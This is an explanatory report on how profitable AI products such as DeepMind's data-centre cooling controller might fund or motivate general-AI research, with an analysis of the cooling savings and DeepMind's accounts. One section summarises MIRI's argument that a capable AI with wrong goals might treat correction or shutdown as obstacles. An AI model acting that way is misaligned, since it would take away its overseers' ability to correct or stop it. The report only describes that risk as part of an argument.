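# How profitable AI products fund and motivate work on general AI, and what that means for proposals to stop

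## What is the problem, and what does "dual use" mean here?

Evans and Gao (2016) reported in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* that a machine-learning system cut the energy needed to cool one of Google's data centres by up to 40 per cent. The system was useful and harmed nobody, but it came from DeepMind, an artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. DeepMind's stated aim was general AI, meaning a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that people do.

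Many researchers think general AI could be dangerous, and some think it could end human life. Their difficulty is that one organisation uses the same staff, methods and money to pursue general AI and to make cooling software, which they consider harmless.

The laboratories are open about this. IBTimes UK quotes Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and head, as saying that the company's mission is to "solve intelligence and use it to solve everything else" through general-purpose learning machines. DeepMind has since merged with Google Brain, which began in 2011 by exploring how AI could change Google's products. The joint laboratory, Google DeepMind, promises "research breakthroughs and transformative products" from a single team. OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, also sell products while they build increasingly general systems.

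### The usual senses of "dual use"

People often call a technology with a good side and a bad side "dual use". The term has two established senses, and neither quite covers the cooling system.

In export law, "dual use" means having both civil and military uses. A 2021 European Union regulation, summarised on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, requires firms to get a permit to export listed dual-use items, including software and technology. The list ranges from nuclear materials to lasers, computers and navigation equipment. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) calls AI "the quintessential dual-use technology" because it can help with almost any task. The paper compares AI with railways, which spread widely but had no destructive power of their own, and nuclear technology, which is very destructive but kept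 fairly secure by governments. AI spreads easily and could also do great damage.

In the life sciences, the two uses are beneficial and harmful, whoever the user is. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, trace this sense through research on bird flu. In work published in 2012, scientists altered the H5N1 virus so that it could pass through the air between mammals. They defended the work as essential to public health, while critics objected that it created a grave new risk. The United States froze federal funding for such research and lifted the freeze only in 2017, after publishing a regulatory framework.

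If "dual use" loosely means anything that can be both beneficial and harmful, it covers nearly everything. Grinbaum and Adomaitis give the example of kitchen knives, which every cook needs but which are used in at least half of knife crime. They suggest that one way to narrow the term is to reserve it for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm through malice or negligence.

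Writers who apply the term to AI still mostly use it to mean misuse by a bad user. *Thorny Roses* (2023), a paper on language technology, defines dual use as the malicious reuse of work created without harmful intent. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) notes that the term has no standard definition in AI and borrows one from a 2023 US executive order. The order describes abilities that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or automatically finding software flaws for an attacker.

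### Why these products are a different case

The cooling system fits none of these definitions comfortably. Its software only runs chillers, so a terrorist would gain little by stealing it. *Thorny Roses* expressly excludes the unintended secondary harms of research, which are the concern with the cooling system. The product may help bring about something dangerous even though it does what its makers and users want and nobody misuses it.

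The safeguards that suit ordinary dual use therefore do not address this problem. An export officer asks who the customer is and what the customer will do with the goods. For cooling software, the answers would be reassuring even if the money it saved went directly into a dangerous research programme.

A chatbot can raise both worries, because a criminal may use it to write malicious code today and its subscriptions may pay for a more powerful successor. Even a filter that blocked every criminal would not stop the subscriptions from funding that successor.

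AI safety researchers also use "dual use" for work that makes AI both safer and more capable, which is closer to the meaning here. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* describes technology as a tree in which each discovery speeds up the ones that depend on it, with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far beyond human ability, at the far end. In this picture, nobody can tell whether a piece of research is good or bad on balance by looking at it alone, because that depends on what later discoveries it leads to and when.

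*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* adds that dual use is a matter of degree. Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to give answers they prefer. The essay treats this method as both a safety technique and a capabilities technique, and the useful question is how much it speeds up AI relative to the safety it adds. A similar question applies to products. Cooling software might bring general AI closer by a trivial amount or by a good deal, and to judge it fairly, we need to estimate that amount as well as the energy saved.

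### The basic terms

Narrow AI, such as the cooling system, is built for one task or a few closely related tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for governments, gives ranking search results, classifying animal species and playing chess as examples. Engineers usually start with the task. As *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) explains, they collect inputs with the correct answers and train the system to reproduce those answers, hoping it will also be right about new inputs.

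Laboratories usually call general AI "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more strictly than "most intellectual work", requiring all or almost all cognitive tasks, and in February 2026 it still called AGI hypothetical. But in October 2026 the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published on AI, and 22.3 per cent of them said that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the definition, since the survey required only a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person.

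General-purpose AI is a weaker notion than AGI, and it exists today. ChatGPT and Claude can write, translate, program and answer questions, though their makers did not build them for any one of these jobs. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns against confusing general-purpose AI with AGI.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes generality, which is about the range of tasks a model can do, from frontier status, which is about its ability compared with other current models. A model can therefore be general-purpose but well behind the frontier. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) uses the term more broadly to include leading models in specialised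 fields, and a law that adopted this wording might apply to a narrow scientific tool.

Capabilities are the tasks that a system can do and how well it does them. Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to increase them, as opposed to work meant to make systems safer, though the two can overlap, as they do with human feedback. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI: the chips, the software that manages them and the data centres that house them. The word often refers to the cost as well. A company can use much of the same hardware to serve paying customers or to train its next model.

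### Why some researchers want to stop, and others do not

The case for stopping capabilities work rests mainly on the claim that developers may be unable to control very capable AI. *The Problem*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes this argument. MIRI, a non-profit that has worked on the problem for two decades, wants governments to halt development. Developers do not design a modern AI model piece by piece, but run a training procedure that adjusts it automatically, and afterwards they cannot explain why it makes a given choice. They can train it to behave well in tests without knowing what goals, if any, it has acquired. A system that can pursue long and difficult tasks must be good at getting round obstacles, and if its goals are wrong, it may treat attempts to correct it or switch it off as obstacles too. If the system is much more capable than any human, developers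 might not get a second chance. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 per cent if governments do not act soon. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose work underlies much of modern AI, has estimated 10 to 20 per cent, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. These figures are judgements, since nobody can measure such a probability, but even the lower one would be a very large risk to accept.

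Some people oppose a stop because they think the evidence is too thin. The World Internet Conference considers crime and other misuse, false information and failures of critical systems the most pressing harms, and says the conditions that might trigger a catastrophe are not well enough understood. It recommends graded safeguards, such as tests for dangerous abilities before release and the option of shutting a system down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that progress up to 2030 could level off or accelerate dramatically, and describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may impose useless rules if they act early or let serious harm occur if they wait. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes the risks seriously and continues to build AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he concedes that AI may advance more slowly than he expects and that some or all of the dangers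 may never appear, and he wants any intervention to be as surgical as possible. Others oppose a stop because they expect the benefits to be very large. In the Cybernews survey, 48.5 per cent of the researchers expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be fairly good or very good, while about 29 per cent expected it to be bad.

Almost 40 per cent of the same researchers nevertheless wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half favoured either slowing or stopping. With 103 respondents, the exact percentages deserve little weight, but evidently some people who don't expect the worst also want a slower pace.

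### The funding, motive and technical links

If the worry is about what a product leads to, we need to explain how it could lead to general AI. There are three plausible ways.

The funding link is the way a product pays for more general research, through its earnings, its savings or the investment these attract. A chatbot's subscribers, for example, may pay for the compute that trains its successor. An example of investment is Anthropic's initial share offering in November 2026, which was the biggest in history, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A share price, though, reflects hopes for future systems as well as sales of present ones.

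The motive link is that a product's success leads owners, investors, staff or governments to want more general systems. Hassabis has said of AI that, if it had been up to him, he would have "left it in the lab for longer and done more things like AlphaFold", DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Dubach quotes this in *Do Not Disturb My Circles* and blames the race to build chatbots.

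The technical link is that building or using a product yields methods, data, tools or cheaper compute for more general systems. WaveNet, a DeepMind speech generator, became the voice of the Google Assistant. Google DeepMind also credits it with introducing much of the technology in today's generative AI.

Each link can hold without the others. Savings on cooling could pay for general research even if the cooling software were of no use in that research. A free product can supply its maker with data even though it earns nothing. A product that loses money and teaches its engineers little may still convince a government that a rival country is ahead. So a laboratory that shows its products are unprofitable has answered only part of the charge about funding, and has not addressed the other links.

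The fact that the same company does both kinds of work doesn't prove any of the links either. They depend on how much the product adds. Google had an enormous advertising income before DeepMind worked on chillers, and ambitious people wanted general AI before anyone could sell it. In an interview that Fortune summarises, Hassabis says Google's purchase of DeepMind spurred Elon Musk and Sam Altman, later co-founders of OpenAI, to join forces. Products seem to have played little part in that rivalry.

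### Whether a halt is feasible, and whether it is desirable

People often confuse whether a halt to capabilities work is feasible with whether it is desirable. A halt is feasible if some company, government or group of governments could bring it about and make it last, and desirable if the world would be better off with it.

The funding and motive links affect whether a stop is feasible because they give the people who could stop a reason to carry on. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training, the first and heaviest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times quotes him as calling this delay "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September. It says the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage,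 according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, and it wants common standards so that careful companies do not lose ground to faster ones. Companies like to stress how much their caution sets them back, so these remarks are weak evidence of how much ground they lost.

Government action also raises practical difficulties. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that staff of the main Western laboratories have asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI research. The request suggests that adequate tools do not exist yet.

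Desirability depends on what people stand to gain and lose. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car, and any sane passenger would decline. A small chance of disaster is enough reason to refuse here, partly because the benefit is trivial. Defenders of AI expect much larger benefits, so their case depends on the odds, on the size of those benefits and on whether achieving them requires general AI at all. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, denies that it does. These three factors determine how much of the eventual risk a useful product helps to create.

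Whether a halt is feasible and whether it is desirable are separate questions. "Somebody else will build it anyway" is a claim about feasibility. If it is true, a halt would fail, but general AI could still be a terrible idea. "These products save lives" is a claim about desirability and has no bearing on whether governments could enforce a halt. However, whether a halt is desirable can depend on whether it can bind everyone. If only the most careful companies stopped, the lead might pass to less careful ones, so a person can consistently want a halt that binds everyone and oppose one that binds a single laboratory.

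## How did machine learning cut the cost of cooling Google's data centres?

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a building with thousands of them needs a large cooling plant. Fans blow cold air past the machines, and coils of cold water absorb the heat from the warmed air. Pumps carry the water to cooling towers, which release the heat outdoors by evaporation. In warm weather, the pumps also send water to chillers, which work like large refrigerators. Operators control the plant through setpoints, which are target values for each piece of equipment, such as the temperature of the water leaving a tower.

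### Why cooling is hard to tune by hand

Changing any setpoint in a data centre's cooling system affects several pieces of equipment. Gao's *Machine Learning Applications for Data Center Optimization*, the paper that began Google's work on cooling with machine learning, gives the example of the air temperature in front of the servers. Changing it alters the load on the chillers, cooling towers, heat exchangers and pumps, and the efficiency of each depends on its load.

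Some of these effects are easy to get wrong. The power a fan needs rises with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed use about a quarter of the power of one at full speed, and spreading the work over more towers usually saves power. Chillers, however, waste power when lightly loaded. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) plots this for a plant in a commercial building. At a load of 200 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts), two chillers used more energy than one, but at 800 tons they used less.

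The best settings also change with the weather and the computers' workload, which had the two largest effects on efficiency in Gao's analysis. Engineers can write rules for common conditions but not for every combination of them, and they can't test thousands of settings in a data centre that has to keep running. Evans and Gao point out that every data centre also has its own architecture and surroundings, so a model tuned for one may not suit another.

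By 2014 Google had already adopted all the obvious best practices, according to Joe Kava, its vice-president for data centres, who is quoted in Data Center Knowledge's *Google Using Machine Learning to Boost Data Center Efficiency*.

### Power usage effectiveness and the 2014 model

The industry's usual measure of this kind of waste is power usage effectiveness, or PUE:

PUE = total energy used by the building ÷ energy used by the computers

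A PUE of 1 would mean that all the electricity went to the computers. Anything above 1 is overhead, which covers cooling, losses in the electrical equipment and smaller items such as lighting. According to Gao, Google's average across its data centres fell from 1.21 in 2008 to 1.12 in 2013, and the decline was slowing.

Gao was an engineer on the data-centre team. Kava (2014), in *Better data centers through machine learning*, says the project started in the time Google lets staff spend on work outside their job description. Gao trained a neural network, a program that adjusts many numerical weights until its outputs match recorded examples. The network had 19 inputs, including the server load, the weather, and the number of pumps, chillers and cooling towers running. His data consisted of about 184,000 readings taken five minutes apart over roughly two years. On readings kept out of training,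 the network's predictions of PUE were off by 0.004 on average.

That test probably overstated the network's accuracy a little. Gao shuffled the readings before dividing them, so many of the test readings were taken just before or after ones the network had trained on, when conditions would have been nearly the same. But he also checked some predictions in working data centres. According to the model, running the cooling water 3°F warmer would lower PUE by about 0.005. Google did so for three weeks and found a difference of about that size, though only when the towers were cooling without the chillers. When an electrical upgrade forced staff to move about 40 per cent of a site's server traffic elsewhere for several days, they used simulations and their own experience to find settings that cut PUE by about 0.02.

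These gains were modest. The model could predict the effect of a change, but people had to think of each change for it to evaluate.

### The recommendation system of 2016

DeepMind's researchers then worked with Google's team on a system that would recommend settings. Evans and Gao describe how it worked:

1. The team collected historical readings from thousands of sensors, such as temperatures, power, pump speeds and setpoints.
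2. They trained an ensemble of neural networks, meaning several networks that do the same job, to predict the average future PUE from these readings.
3. They trained two further ensembles, one to predict the temperature in the data centre over the next hour and the other to predict the pressure.
4. The first ensemble served to find actions that should lower PUE. The other two simulated those actions, so that the system would not recommend anything that broke an operating limit.
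5. Human operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out.

The team tested the system in a live data centre by switching its recommendations on and off. A graph of what the post calls a typical day shows PUE dropping sharply when the recommendations were switched on, staying low, and jumping back up when they were switched off. This is decent evidence that the system worked, because the building and its equipment stayed the same and a change in the weather is unlikely to have coincided with both switches.

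The size of the effect is less certain. In the post's summary, Evans and Gao report savings of "up to" 40 per cent of cooling energy, but in the passage on the test they say the system consistently achieved 40 per cent. They don't name the site or give the number of days of testing or the PUE before and after, though they do say the resulting PUE was the lowest the site had ever recorded.

ZME Science quotes Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, as saying the system was already in use across a "double-digit percentage" of Google's data centres and would reach all of them by the end of that year.

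### What the 15 per cent refers to

According to Evans and Gao, the 40 per cent cut in cooling energy amounted to a 15 per cent reduction in "overall PUE overhead", which is PUE minus 1. The test site's PUE isn't public, but Google's fleet average for 2013 was 1.12. A data centre with that PUE uses 0.12 units of energy on everything else for each unit that its computers use. Cutting the 0.12 by 15 per cent, or 0.018, would lower its PUE to about 1.10 and its total energy use by about 1.6 per cent. Any efficient site would give a similar answer.

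Much of the press misreported the result. ITPro's *Google cuts datacentre energy use thanks to AI* says Google cut "datacentre energy by 15 per cent", and ZME Science says the company's overall power consumption fell by 15 per cent. At a PUE of 1.12, neither could be true. Cutting 1.12 by 15 per cent gives 0.95, which would mean the whole building used less electricity than the computers inside it. Even eliminating all cooling energy and electrical losses would save only 0.12 out of 1.12, or just under 11 per cent.

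The same figures imply that cooling used little of Google's energy by then. If a 40 per cent cut in cooling energy removed 15 per cent of the overhead, cooling made up about three-eighths of the overhead, which at a PUE of 1.12 is about 4 per cent of the building's total energy use. In a typical data centre, cooling takes 30 to 40 per cent of the energy, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). An operator of a typical data centre who cut cooling energy by only 15 per cent would therefore cut total energy use by about 5 per cent, roughly three times the total saving Google got from its 40 per cent cut. So the method could be worth more per building to companies that cool less efficiently than Google.

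### Direct control from 2018

The operators liked the system's recommendations and learned some new practices from them, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but checking and entering each change took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that operates the plant directly.

Every five minutes, the system takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors. Neural networks in Google's cloud predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the system picks the one that should use the least energy while meeting safety constraints. It sends the chosen actions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

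Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms. The system estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. Actions must pass two checks, one in the cloud against a list of constraints the operators wrote and one on site. Google monitors the controller continuously and keeps it in constant communication with the plant. If the controller breaks a constraint, the plant automatically falls back to a neutral state, and a smooth handover prevents sudden changes to the equipment. The older rules remain available as a backup, and the operators can override the controller at any time.

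Google also restricted the controller to a narrow range of settings, accepting smaller savings in return for reliability. At launch, the plants it controlled used 12 per cent less energy per ton of cooling than before, and nine months later they used about 30 per cent less. Gamble and Gao attribute the larger saving to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. One operator was struck that the system had learned to use winter weather to make colder water than usual, which lowered the energy needed for cooling.

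The new system's 30 per cent is a long-run average for energy per ton of cooling, compared with past performance. The old system's 40 per cent comes from switching it on and off at one site, so the lower figure doesn't mean the new system was worse. Past performance is the weaker comparison because a plant's weather, workload and equipment can all change over the months. More data may well have improved the controller, but other changes could also have contributed to the rise in savings.

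### What the published trials found

Two papers by researchers at Google and DeepMind say much more about their tests, and both report smaller savings.

Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, adjusted the fans and water valves that cool the air on the server floor, rather than the chillers and towers. The site's existing controllers each ran one cooling unit, so some units might do little while others ran at full capacity to compensate. The new controller managed all the units together. In model-predictive control, the controller uses a model to predict the results of different series of actions, picks the cheapest series and carries out only its first step. It then repeats the calculation with fresh readings, in this case every 30 seconds.

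Lazic and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to about three hours of data, collected by varying the fans and valves at random within safe limits. A second model was trained on a week of ordinary operating records, 56 times as much data, but cooling cost more when it was in control. The old controllers had held conditions so steady that the records contained little information about the effects of changing a setting.

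Cooling cost about 6 per cent less under the new controller than under the old ones when it aimed at the same targets, and about 9 per cent less when it could regulate the air in front of the servers directly. The new controller did worse than the old ones when the load was low and the incoming water was cool. The evidence is thin because the comparison used only about a day of the new control and a week of the old, and Lazic and colleagues say that an exact figure would need longer experiments. In the peer reviews published by NIPS (2018), the conference where the paper appeared, one reviewer wanted a comparison with DeepMind's earlier system, and another noticed that the temperature of the incoming water differed between test runs.

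Luo and colleagues applied DeepMind's approach outside Google. Working with Trane Technologies, which makes building-management systems, they controlled the chiller plants of a university campus and of a commercial complex with shops, flats and a clinic. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system improves its choices by acting and observing the results. An ensemble of neural networks predicts how much energy each of up to 100,000 possible actions would use and whether it would breach an operating limit. The system discards actions that seem likely to breach a limit, then usually chooses the one with the lowest predicted energy use, with a penalty for uncertain predictions. It occasionally tries a less certain action in order to learn.

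The researchers tested the learned controller more carefully than Google's earlier systems had been tested. For three months, it alternated days with Trane's rule-based controller. The researchers excluded data from the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller saved about 9 per cent of the energy at the university and 13 per cent at the commercial complex, and it kept within the comfort limits about as often as the rule-based one.

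The same trial shows how much human work such a system can need. This controller also learned poorly from the old records, and at first its networks' predictions of energy use did not depend on the settings at all. The team wrote tests based on engineers' knowledge to detect this, and later trained only on data from the learned controller's own operation, although they had about ten times as much from the old rules. They used a hand-written rule to set the number of chillers running. They also had to turn the building managers' informal knowledge into 59 limits on actions and 24 on the resulting conditions, some of which contradicted each other. Luo and colleagues conclude that no off-the-shelf algorithm would have worked.

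### Why the percentages differ

| System | What fell | Compared with | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evans and Gao | Cooling energy at one data centre | The same site with recommendations off | Up to 40% |
| Gamble and Gao | Energy per ton of cooling at several data centres | Performance before AI control | 12%, rising to about 30% |
| Lazic and colleagues | Cost of cooling one server floor | A week under hand-tuned controllers | About 9% |
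| Luo and colleagues | Chiller-plant energy at two commercial sites | Tuned rules on alternate days | 9% and 13% |

The four savings are shares of different quantities, so they can't be used to rank the systems. A new controller's measured saving also tends to be larger if the plant was badly run before. Engineers tuned the existing rules while preparing the buildings for the commercial trials, and Luo and colleagues think the saving would have been larger over an average plant for that reason.

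Savings vary with weather and workload even within one building. The commercial system saved the most on cool days with light loads. On hot, busy days the equipment ran close to full capacity, which left the controller few options. Savings in the commercial trial grew over time, as they had at Google. Luo and colleagues suggest that more data, software fixes during the trial, and autumn weather that gave the controller more room may have contributed. Software fixes and weather might also help explain Google's rise from 12 to 30 per cent.

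Nobody outside Google appears to have measured the 40 or 30 per cent savings, and both figures come from company posts that don't include the underlying data. In 2016 Evans and Gao promised a publication explaining their method, but when DeepMind researchers referred to the system in 2022, they cited the 2018 post. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) says the 40 per cent claim lacked peer review and could not be reproduced. This criticism seems fair, but the paper attributes it to Lazic and colleagues, who credit DeepMind with demonstrating an improvement.

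The type of algorithm Google uses is also in some doubt. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's controller as reinforcement learning until a public primary source confirms it. Luo and colleagues call their own algorithm similar to Google's, so Google's probably also predicts the results of many actions and picks a good one. Whether that counts as reinforcement learning is mostly a matter of definition.

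### Learned cooling control in 2025 and 2026

Other organisations have since found savings in working data centres, so the evidence for the general claim no longer comes only from Google. Zhan and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, ran a learned controller in a large commercial data centre for 2,000 hours in total. They report 14 to 21 per cent less cooling energy and no breach of a safety limit. Their system learned from existing records, a kind of data that had given the Google researchers poor results. To compensate, they built physical laws and the layout of the room into the model. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that a pilot region used 20 per cent less energy for the supply fans and 4 per cent less water, and that the company was extending the system to its other data centres. Like Google, Meta measured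 its own product, and supply fans are only part of a cooling system.

Most of the research has not been tested in a real plant. *Transforming Cooling Optimization for Green Data Center via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found savings of 11 per cent in a simulator and 15 per cent on records from a Singapore supercomputing centre, where the researchers could not test the controller directly. Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, classified 28 studies of data-centre control and found that 18 relied on simulation alone, while five reached physical hardware or a working facility. They worked from abstracts, so the counts are approximate. They also cite a review in which the savings from machine learning ranged from 2 to 89 per cent, too wide a range for a buyer to predict savings from. In early 2025, Zhan and colleagues wrote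 that most data centres still used conventional, hand-tuned controllers.

All these percentages assume that the amount of computing stays the same. Ullah and colleagues propose subtracting whatever extra energy people use because computing has become cheaper:

net saving = energy saved at the old level of demand − energy used by the extra demand

In the example above, where PUE fell from 1.12 to about 1.10, a 1.6 per cent rise in computing would use up the saving. Cheaper cooling would probably cause only part of such a rise, because electricity is only one of the costs of computing. The size of that part is unknown because none of the 28 studies included the extra demand in its results.

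## Could savings like these pay for a laboratory such as DeepMind?

Google did not give a dollar figure for the savings when it announced them in 2016, but we can estimate one from the amount of electricity involved.

### What the electricity was worth

At a PUE of 1.12, the system's reduction of 0.018 comes to about 1.6 per cent of a data centre's total energy use. Suppose that Google managed this in every data centre, that it used about 4.4 million megawatt-hours (MWh) of electricity a year, roughly its consumption in 2014, and that it paid $60 to $100 per MWh:

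energy saved = 4,400,000 MWh × (0.018 ÷ 1.12) ≈ 71,000 MWh a year

value = 71,000 MWh × $60 to $100 ≈ $4 million to $7 million a year

The consumption and the prices are assumptions, so only the rough size of the answer matters. It is also a gross figure, since it leaves out what Google spent on building and running the system. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Energy saved per year | Value per year |
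|---|---|---|
| As above | 71,000 MWh | $4–7 million |
| The system saves 30% of cooling energy, not 40% | 53,000 MWh | $3–5 million |
| Average PUE is 1.20, not 1.12 | 110,000 MWh | $7–11 million |
| Google uses twice as much electricity | 141,000 MWh | $8–14 million |
| All overhead disappears (a PUE of 1) | 471,000 MWh | $28–47 million |

No real system could achieve the savings in the last row, because that would require cooling that uses no electricity and electrical equipment that wastes none. On these assumptions, Google's entire annual electricity bill would have been $264 million to $440 million, so a better cooling controller could not have saved hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

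Some of the press thought the sums might be that large. Business Insider guessed in *Google is using DeepMind's AI to slash its enormous electricity bill* that the savings could be "tens, or even hundreds, of millions of dollars" across all the data centres, without saying over what period. The article also described the 15 per cent as a reduction in PUE itself. Taking 15 per cent off the whole electricity bill would give $40 million to $66 million a year, about nine times too much, and hundreds of millions over a few years. This mistake may explain the higher guesses.

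A total above $100 million is still possible over a long enough period. If Google's electricity use grew by a quarter every year, the savings over ten years would total $140 million to $235 million. That assumes Google's engineers would not have improved the old controls in the meantime, but they probably would have, given how much they had already improved them before 2014.

### What DeepMind cost

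Google paid £400 million for DeepMind in 2014, according to *Google Waives $1.5 Billion DeepMind Loan as AI Costs Mount* (Thomson, 2020). At $7 million a year, the cooling savings would take more than 80 years to cover that price.

DeepMind's running costs soon exceeded its purchase price. eFinancialCareers (2019) puts the wage bill of its UK company, including pensions and travel, at £105 million in 2016, £200 million in 2017 and £400 million in 2018. Bloomberg's *Alphabet's DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* (2019) reports that the company's revenue was only £54.4 million in 2017 and £102.8 million in 2018, with losses of £302.2 million and £470.2 million in those years. In 2019, revenue rose to £265.5 million, but the loss grew slightly, to £476.6 million.

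Staff and related costs made up most of DeepMind's spending in 2019, at £468 million for about 1,000 employees, according to The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* (2020). At the exchange rate Thomson uses, the estimated cooling savings were worth £3 million to £5 million a year, enough to pay for 7 to 11 average employees. Total administration expenses in 2019 were £717 million, according to DeepMind's accounts, so the savings would have covered less than three days of expenses. Google was probably using more electricity by 2019 than in 2014, but even if its consumption had tripled, the savings would have covered only 1 to 2 per cent of DeepMind's expenses.

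### How the losses became profits

At first Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered much of the gap with loans. By the end of 2018 DeepMind had debts of £1.04 billion due within a year, including £883 million owed to Alphabet, according to City A.M.'s *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts*. In 2019 an Irish subsidiary of Google waived about £1.1 billion of loans and interest.

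DeepMind made its first profit, £43.8 million, the next year. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* notes that the company sold only to other Google companies and gave no specific reason for the jump in its revenue, though later accounts suggest one. The table below compares the last two years of losses with the four years after the first profit. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2022* (2023), and those for 2023 and 2024 come from its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*.

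| Year | Revenue (£ million) | Administration expenses (£ million) | Revenue as a share of expenses | Profit or loss (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 103 | 568 | 18% | −470 |
| 2019 | 266 | 717 | 37% | −477 |
| 2021 | 1,365 | 1,254 | 109% | 102 |
| 2022 | 1,081 | 1,010 | 107% | 61 |
| 2023 | 1,527 | 1,391 | 110% | 113 |
| 2024 | 1,325 | 1,114 | 119% | 174 |

DeepMind did not become profitable by cutting its costs or finding customers. Other Alphabet companies started paying it more than it spent.

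A transfer price is the price that one company in a group charges another. A common way to set it is the cost-plus method, in which the company doing the work bills its costs plus a margin to the company that ordered it. With a margin of 10 per cent, a laboratory that spends £100 million bills £110 million and reports a profit of £10 million. If the parent orders twice as much research, the profit doubles, though nobody outside the group has bought anything.

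OpenAI's UK subsidiary works this way, according to Világgazdaság's *Brutális összegeket fizet az OpenAI Londonban* (2026). The subsidiary reported a pre-tax profit of £31.7 million for 2025, when OpenAI as a whole made a large operating loss.

According to DeepMind's accounts, its fees include a margin and its revenue depends on "underlying financial results as agreed between parties", though the accounts don't use the term "cost-plus". The numbers fit that description. In 2022 expenses fell by £244 million and revenue by £284 million. In 2024 revenue fell by £202 million and profit rose by more than half, which would be strange for a company selling to the public.

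Alphabet can't set these prices entirely as it likes. Tax authorities generally expect a transfer price to be close to what unrelated companies would agree on, since a group could otherwise shift its profits to wherever taxes are lowest. DeepMind's auditor also reviewed its transfer-pricing policy. But these rules cover whether the price is fair, not whether the research is worth buying, and Alphabet alone decides how much to order. DeepMind's revenue therefore reflects how much Alphabet was willing to spend on the laboratory and is weak evidence of what an outside customer would have paid.

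DeepMind's early losses don't prove that it was a bad investment. If its work added more value to Google's products than Google paid for it, the benefit would appear in Google's accounts instead of DeepMind's. The cooling savings, for example, lowered Google's electricity bill and brought DeepMind money only if Google chose to pass some on. DeepMind's accounts don't break revenue down by project, so they don't show how much it received for cooling.

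The loans and the fees also funded DeepMind in much the same way. A parent that lends its laboratory £100 million and later cancels the debt has spent the same amount as one that pays £100 million for research, apart from tax and timing. DeepMind returned some of the money to its parent through a £175 million dividend in 2023. Despite five profitable years, DeepMind had an accumulated deficit of £559 million at the end of 2024, and Google was still promising in writing to support it for at least another year.

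### What the accounts leave out

The UK company's accounts probably understate what the laboratory costs. According to the accounts, the 2023 merger with Google Brain "had no impact on the operations of the company", so they cover only one legal entity in a larger organisation. Other Alphabet companies employ the people who work for DeepMind and bill it for them.

Computing costs are even harder to determine. Staff and related costs rose from £826 million in 2023 to £1,012 million in 2024, but all other administration expenses fell from about £564 million to about £102 million. DeepMind attributes the fall in its total expenses to lower charges from other group companies. A laboratory that trains frontier models can hardly have cut its non-staff needs that much, so other parts of Alphabet probably bear most of the cost of its compute. If so, the cooling savings are an even smaller share of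 its real budget.

### What the cooling project did for DeepMind

The project may have mattered more as evidence that DeepMind was useful. In 2016 the laboratory was famous for a program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go, and it had begun working with British hospitals. Business Insider said DeepMind had "yet to make any money for Google, until now". A longer version of the article, published by the World Economic Forum as *Google harnesses the power of AI to cut energy use*, said Google had "finally revealed a commercial use" for its purchase.

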